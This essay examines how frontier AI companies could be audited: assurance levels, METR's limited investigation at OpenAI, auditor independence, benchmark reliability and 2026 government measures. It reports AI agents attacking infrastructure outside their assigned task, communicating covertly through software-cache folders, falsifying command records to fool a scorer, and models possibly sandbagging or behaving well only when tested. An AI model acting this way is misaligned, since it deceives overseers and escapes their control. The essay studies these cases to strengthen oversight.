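AAL-3 auditors would monitor the company's models and computing power continuously, so they would not need to sample. They could look for chips running something not on the list, which would let them say that no large model had gone into use without passing. A small violation could still escape them. Brundage and colleagues point out that carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, for example, has large consequences but leaves little trace.

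At AAL-4, the auditors would assume the company was trying to cheat. They would check signed records from the hardware, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, inspect buildings without warning, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. If the claim passed these checks, even a hostile government might have grounds to believe it.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), shows what access a leading company has granted in practice. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR accepted free usage credits but no payment.

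METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the question of whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

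Under these terms, METR could test claims such as "the agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned task", which it found to be true. It could not test the claim "we have fixed the cause", because that would have required evidence about training and the fixes.

The investigators had unusually deep access within the agreed scope. They read raw records of the agents' reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and depended on the data OpenAI supplied. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers as well.

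OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. This is good evidence that the data were complete, but only for one message board during one week. An AAL-3 auditor would need comparable evidence for a whole company.

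OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could state whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

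The investigation doesn't match any one of the four levels. Six days is short even for AAL-1, the access to incident records and interviews was closer to AAL-2, and the investigation covered a single incident. Each level combines a length of time, a depth of access and a breadth of scope, but a company can allow more of one than another. METR's list of what it was not allowed to examine is more informative than a single level would have been.

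### Auditees that deceive

Brundage calls the most obvious objection "the Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. A company with enough to gain could show its auditors a well-behaved system and use another. More testing of the system it showed them would not help, because the tests could not establish whether the company actually uses that system. He therefore thinks auditors can solve the problem only by examining the organisation.

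At AAL-2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. This is only a partial defence. The emissions testers had the right cars, but the software in those cars recognised the test. An AI model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly or behave well, and a matching signature would not reveal this. AAL-2 auditors would use the model's internals to help look for such behaviour, though Brundage and colleagues don't expect this level to uncover sophisticated fraud.

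Their main reply is that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would make deception much harder. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, requiring a full account of computing power, and placing auditors permanently inside companies, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the most important banks. The plan is reasonable, but it doesn't yet answer the objection, because deception is most likely when a company has a lot to hide, and the levels meant for that situation were not available when the paper appeared.

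The AI systems may also deceive auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors thought AI was at least a few months away from being able to carry out very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. In July, agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR found false entries of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The ones it found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that this model had misled it.

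### Benchmarks as weak evidence

An AAL-4 audit could establish that all of a company's models had passed their misuse tests, but the tests might be poor. Many of them are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Sean McGregor, Brundage's colleague at AVERI, led a project to measure how reliable benchmarks are. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 possible remedies. They used the results to build a scoring system called BenchRisk.

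BenchRisk calculates the risk from each problem as its severity multiplied by its likelihood. The likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and falls with each remedy that the benchmark's creators adopt. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can adjust their models until the score improves. This problem has a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8. Restricting how often developers can run the benchmark cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. BenchRisk awards the benchmark the difference, 0.56 points. It scales the points from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness, intelligibility and longevity.

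All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses. They scored worst on longevity, which is how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. AILuminate, the benchmark AVERI used in the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, scored 75 for longevity, and a private version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, and six scored zero. Important parts of the two highest-scoring tests are secret. Academic researchers usually publish their test data so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train on the questions. Another common fault was a task too broad for any set of questions to reasonably cover, and 16 benchmarks had no remedy for this.

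These scores depend heavily on judgement. When five co-authors independently assessed one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, and a standard measure of their agreement was moderate, at 0.53. AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, and shares an author with BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark creators score their own work without supplying evidence, because they believe the creators know it best. That would bring back the reliance on a developer's word that audits are supposed to reduce.

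BenchRisk thus largely confirms that benchmarks are weak evidence. It is more useful as a guide to which results an auditor should distrust and how to improve the tests. Brundage suggests that auditors apply it to companies' private evaluations and publish a judgement of the evaluations' quality without revealing the questions. The auditors could then check which remedies a company had adopted. A high score would not show that the model was safe, because even a sound test can produce a bad result.

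### Methods that lag behind the systems

Standards bodies often take years to revise a standard, while AI capabilities can change within months. To keep audits current, Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the behaviour of the company's public service.

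This should work well for a finding that was right in March but no longer holds in April. But monitoring software can only report that something has changed, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit. Monitoring is also less useful against behaviour that nobody thought to monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent each other messages by creating folders in the cache of a tool for installing software. Auditors watching chip use and the company's public service would have had little reason to look there.

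For this reason, the 2026 paper recommends that auditors also search for unexpected failures without a fixed script, and that they be free to widen the audit if they find any. METR did not have that freedom, because its agreement with OpenAI put everything beyond the seven questions out of scope.

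## Who audits, who pays and why companies would agree

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but that alone did not make it fully independent. An auditor is independent to the extent that it can report bad news without losing something it needs, such as money, access, future invitations or the goodwill of former colleagues.

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said he could not publish on every topic he thought important, because the company had become so prominent and so many people reviewed what it published. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies on them, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, as he found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He thought the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at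 stake. He also wanted to work on issues that affect all AI companies.

In his last job at OpenAI, he advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He concluded that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready. He added that being ready now is different from being on track to be ready in time, which depends on how companies' safety culture develops, what regulators do and how difficult safety turns out to be. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

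*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this qualification but treats his departure as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. OpenAI split his team among other teams, but Brundage himself still encouraged people to work at the company. His judgement about readiness was hardly a verifiable claim, because there was no agreed test for it and he had given his detailed criticisms to the executives and board in private.

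### AVERI's funding

AVERI is a think tank that researches audit methods, helps write standards and argues for policies that would make audits universal. It runs pilot audits, such as the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, but does not aim to become the main auditor. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies and startups to do most of the auditing. He has suggested "dream teams" that combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

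By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. At the planned rate of spending, the money would last about 14 months. The donors included Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Geoff Ralston, and Craig Falls. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies also donated, but no current executives did. According to Brundage, no donor supplied a majority of the funding.

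AVERI accepts usage credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered credits by the launch. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered him funding, credits and early access to models, without asking to review his publications. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

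AVERI's rule on cash is stricter than the policies of three other research groups. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists Google among the organisations that fund it or have contracts with it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test, takes donations from AI labs but requires them to accept its standard testing policy.

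Credits create a weaker tie than cash because AVERI can't pay salaries with them. Five companies offer them, so AVERI could lose one company's credits and continue most of its research. But it couldn't use Google's credits to test an OpenAI model, so any company it examines controls a resource the work needs, just as OpenAI controlled METR's usage limits. If AVERI paid the normal price, it would no longer be accepting a favour, though the company could still refuse access.

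The employees' donations are harder to judge. AI company staff often own shares in their employer and might benefit if audits were harder on its rivals. They may also know of problems that outsiders have missed, and Brundage told Kahn that such donors "would love to see more accountability." The launch post doesn't give the amounts, so readers can't tell how much AVERI depends on these donations.

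The AI Underwriting Company, an AVERI donor that insures AI and writes standards for it, has a more direct commercial interest in auditing. Brundage says the company values audits as a way to check compliance with its standards. The company and the accountants' body AICPA also offer a combined security examination and AI certification. More demand for audits would probably bring the company more business. That is a reason to be careful with AVERI's arguments for more auditing, though it gives AVERI no reason to go easy on developers.

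### When the auditee pays

Most audit firms would need far more money than donors are likely to give, and the obvious source is the company they audit. This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose that an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer. It expects to keep the contract for five more years if its report is friendly and to lose it if the report is harsh. A harsh report therefore costs the firm $1 million. If it hides a serious problem instead, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out. On money alone, honesty pays only if exposure would cost the firm more than $10 million, because

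0.1 × $10 million = $1 million.

A system meant to detect dishonest developers should not depend on the auditors' good character, though many auditors would be honest anyway and a reputation for honesty might attract other clients.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several remedies. Auditors could disclose their financial ties, which would help readers judge a report but leave the $1 million incentive in place. Cooling-off periods would delay moves between an audit firm and the companies it audits, so auditors would be less tempted to please a future employer. They would also worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance skills, and that AI companies often hire them away with lucrative offers. A two-year cooling-off period would have kept Brundage from auditing OpenAI until October 2026.

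Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund. The paper's broader principle is that auditees "can pay but not select". If someone else assigned the auditors, an audit firm would no longer lose its next contract for writing a harsh report, and most of the $1 million incentive would disappear. This is the strongest of the remedies, provided that the developers don't control whoever assigns the auditors.

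Brundage also wants a body to oversee the auditors. His model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US nonprofit that Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Brundage imagines an AI equivalent that would pay better than the government to attract experts, but would answer to the public and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. In the example above, if inspections raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 50%, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough to make dishonesty unprofitable.

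Until such a body exists, AVERI expects to do some of this work through "soft pressure", without formal powers. AVERI also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle questions such as whether auditors should use company laptops. If AVERI writes standards, tests them in pilots and then judges other auditors by them, it will partly be reviewing its own work.

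### Standards, incentives and evidence

Independent auditors can do little if developers won't give them access. In a June 2025 post, *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage set out what he called a governance triad. Standards are a detailed agreement on what counts as "safe and secure enough". Incentives give leading developers a reason to follow the standards. Evidence lets competitors, governments and the public see whether those developers follow them.

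Audits supply only part of the evidence. Companies can also publish information that others can easily check, such as a score on a safety benchmark. If strong whistleblower protections let employees safely report flagrant violations and nobody reports one, outsiders have some reason to think there wasn't one. Brundage wants companies to rely on all of these sources, since each is imperfect.

The incentive he prefers is a US federal law that fines companies for violating specific standards and rewards them for reporting mistakes honestly. Such a fine would change the payoffs in the game between two firms. He would also like pressure from several other sources:

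- Governments and businesses could refuse to buy from developers that don't meet a standard.
- Insurers could charge audited companies less, or require an audit before insuring them at all.
- Investors and lenders could ask for an audit before committing large sums.
- Consumers could choose products using independent scorecards.
- Governments could attach safety conditions to imports of restricted goods, such as advanced chips.

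Some of these could work without new laws. Kahn points out that if a developer sold shares to the public without employing safety auditors and then had a serious accident, shareholders might sue. Brundage told Kahn that insurance was "moving quickly", but he had written in June 2025 that cyber insurance had not obviously been a great success.

Private incentives probably work better for preventing ordinary failures than catastrophes. An insurer whose policy covers losses up to $100 million would pay the same for a $100 million accident as for a $100 billion one, so it has no more reason to worry about the larger one. A business customer has more reason to pay for checks on whether a model will delete its files than on whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon. Someone has to demand evidence on behalf of people who are not customers, which may be why Brundage puts government fines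 first.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now advises AVERI, proposed private governance of AI in a March 2025 essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025) reproduces. He developed the plan the next month in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteer to meet the standards. In return, those developers would get protection from certain lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Brundage's preferred law would instead punish companies that break the standards.

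In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage published his comments on Ball's March essay and some of Ball's replies. He found the idea appealing and thought it might be politically feasible, but the two reached no conclusion, and he wasn't sure he endorsed all of his own comments. His triad allows for Ball's approach, since he accepts that people may prefer government rewards to fines, or private incentives to both.

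The value of Ball's reward depends on how much developers fear being sued. A company that expects to lose $50 million a year in lawsuits has much more reason to seek certification than one that expects to lose nothing. An essay in The Dispatch argues that private governance therefore depends on the threat of liability, so reforming liability law would be counterproductive. It adds that governments may stop learning about AI if private bodies do the work for them. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's general vision but thinks it has limits if AI becomes transformative or governments start treating it as a security matter. Certification relies on market pressure, which is weaker when the most capable systems are not for sale.

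### What governments had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | What it requires | Legal force | Closest assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act** | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, from 2028 | State law, with fines | AAL-2 for company records; no fixed level for testing models |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Free access for external evaluators to models that could pose systemic risks | One way to comply with the EU AI Act | AAL-1 |
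| **White House accord** | An external auditor to assess each company's internal controls | Voluntary | None specified |

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest. It made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, describes the audit in detail.

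Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has done so and assesses its internal controls. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

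Access to internal records across the company resembles AAL-2, but the text doesn't expressly require auditors to test any models. It also largely lets the company decide how strict its plan should be. One clause, closer to what Brundage and his co-authors wanted in 2020, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The audit covers this clause too, so the auditor has to check some of the company's public claims.

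The independence rules solve only part of the payment problem. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, so an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

The fines are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least as much as the first fine, so a developer might not lose money by skipping its first audit.

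The engrossed text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, according to Kaplan. The law would still apply to a developer that has trained even one model above that threshold, but its plan would not have to cover models below it, however capable they were.

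Developers could comply with a federal law instead if it required roughly equivalent audits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal oversight of frontier AI and has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name.

The EU's Code of Practice is narrower. According to Kahn, it requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them. This is closest to AAL-1, and it doesn't cover the evaluators' salaries.

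Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to review the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that its text allows for turning these steps into law later.

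The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

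A company's claim that it has hired an external auditor will be easy to verify in January, but it will provide very little information about safety. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards must be in place.

### Objections to an audit industry

The Center for Democracy and Technology, the advocacy group where Miranda Bogen works, warns that badly designed assessments may protect companies more than people. A company could choose a narrow audit, pass it, and use the result to reassure customers and regulators about risks that nobody examined. Ball's plan would also give companies legal protection. If a certified model helped a criminal commit fraud, the victims might be unable to sue the developer, even if the certifier had done poor work.

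Brundage proposes making the limits of each audit visible by grading the assurance and listing the conditions on which each finding depends. He also suggests legal protection for auditors who report things that companies don't want to hear. These are good safeguards against misleading reports, but a company that only wants reassurance has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from her suggestion that auditors meet minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, hold accreditation. Her criticism is still correct, and it is close to Brundage's case for a PCAOB for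 AI. In January 2026 he had warned about auditors producing large numbers of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines, and the White House then gave the companies four weeks to hire auditors.

Governments could avoid part of this problem by doing the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would rely on a new industry of private assessors. It argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs. A government team would not need repeat business from the companies, but it would need enough skilled staff. The framework also requires a government evaluation before release, though developers could release a model without one if the agency missed its deadline. Brundage's hybrid oversight body is meant to ease the staff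 shortage by paying more, but it would supervise private auditors, who could still depend on the companies for income.

Opponents of mandatory audits worry about regulatory capture, in which the companies that a rule is supposed to restrain shape it to suit themselves. Large developers can afford to send experts to every standards committee and to pay for the audits. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. A large company might therefore support a costly requirement because it hurts smaller rivals more.

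Illinois reduces this danger by exempting developers below $500 million in revenue. Brundage argues more broadly that pressure should come from many independent sources, so that a company that captured one regulator would still have to satisfy insurers, investors and customers. This works less well if these sources all adopt the same standard, because whoever controls the standard influences all of them. He wants the sources to agree on some requirements and differ on others. But he also suggests that an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could keep the standards up to date, which would give large developers much of the influence that opponents of mandates fear.
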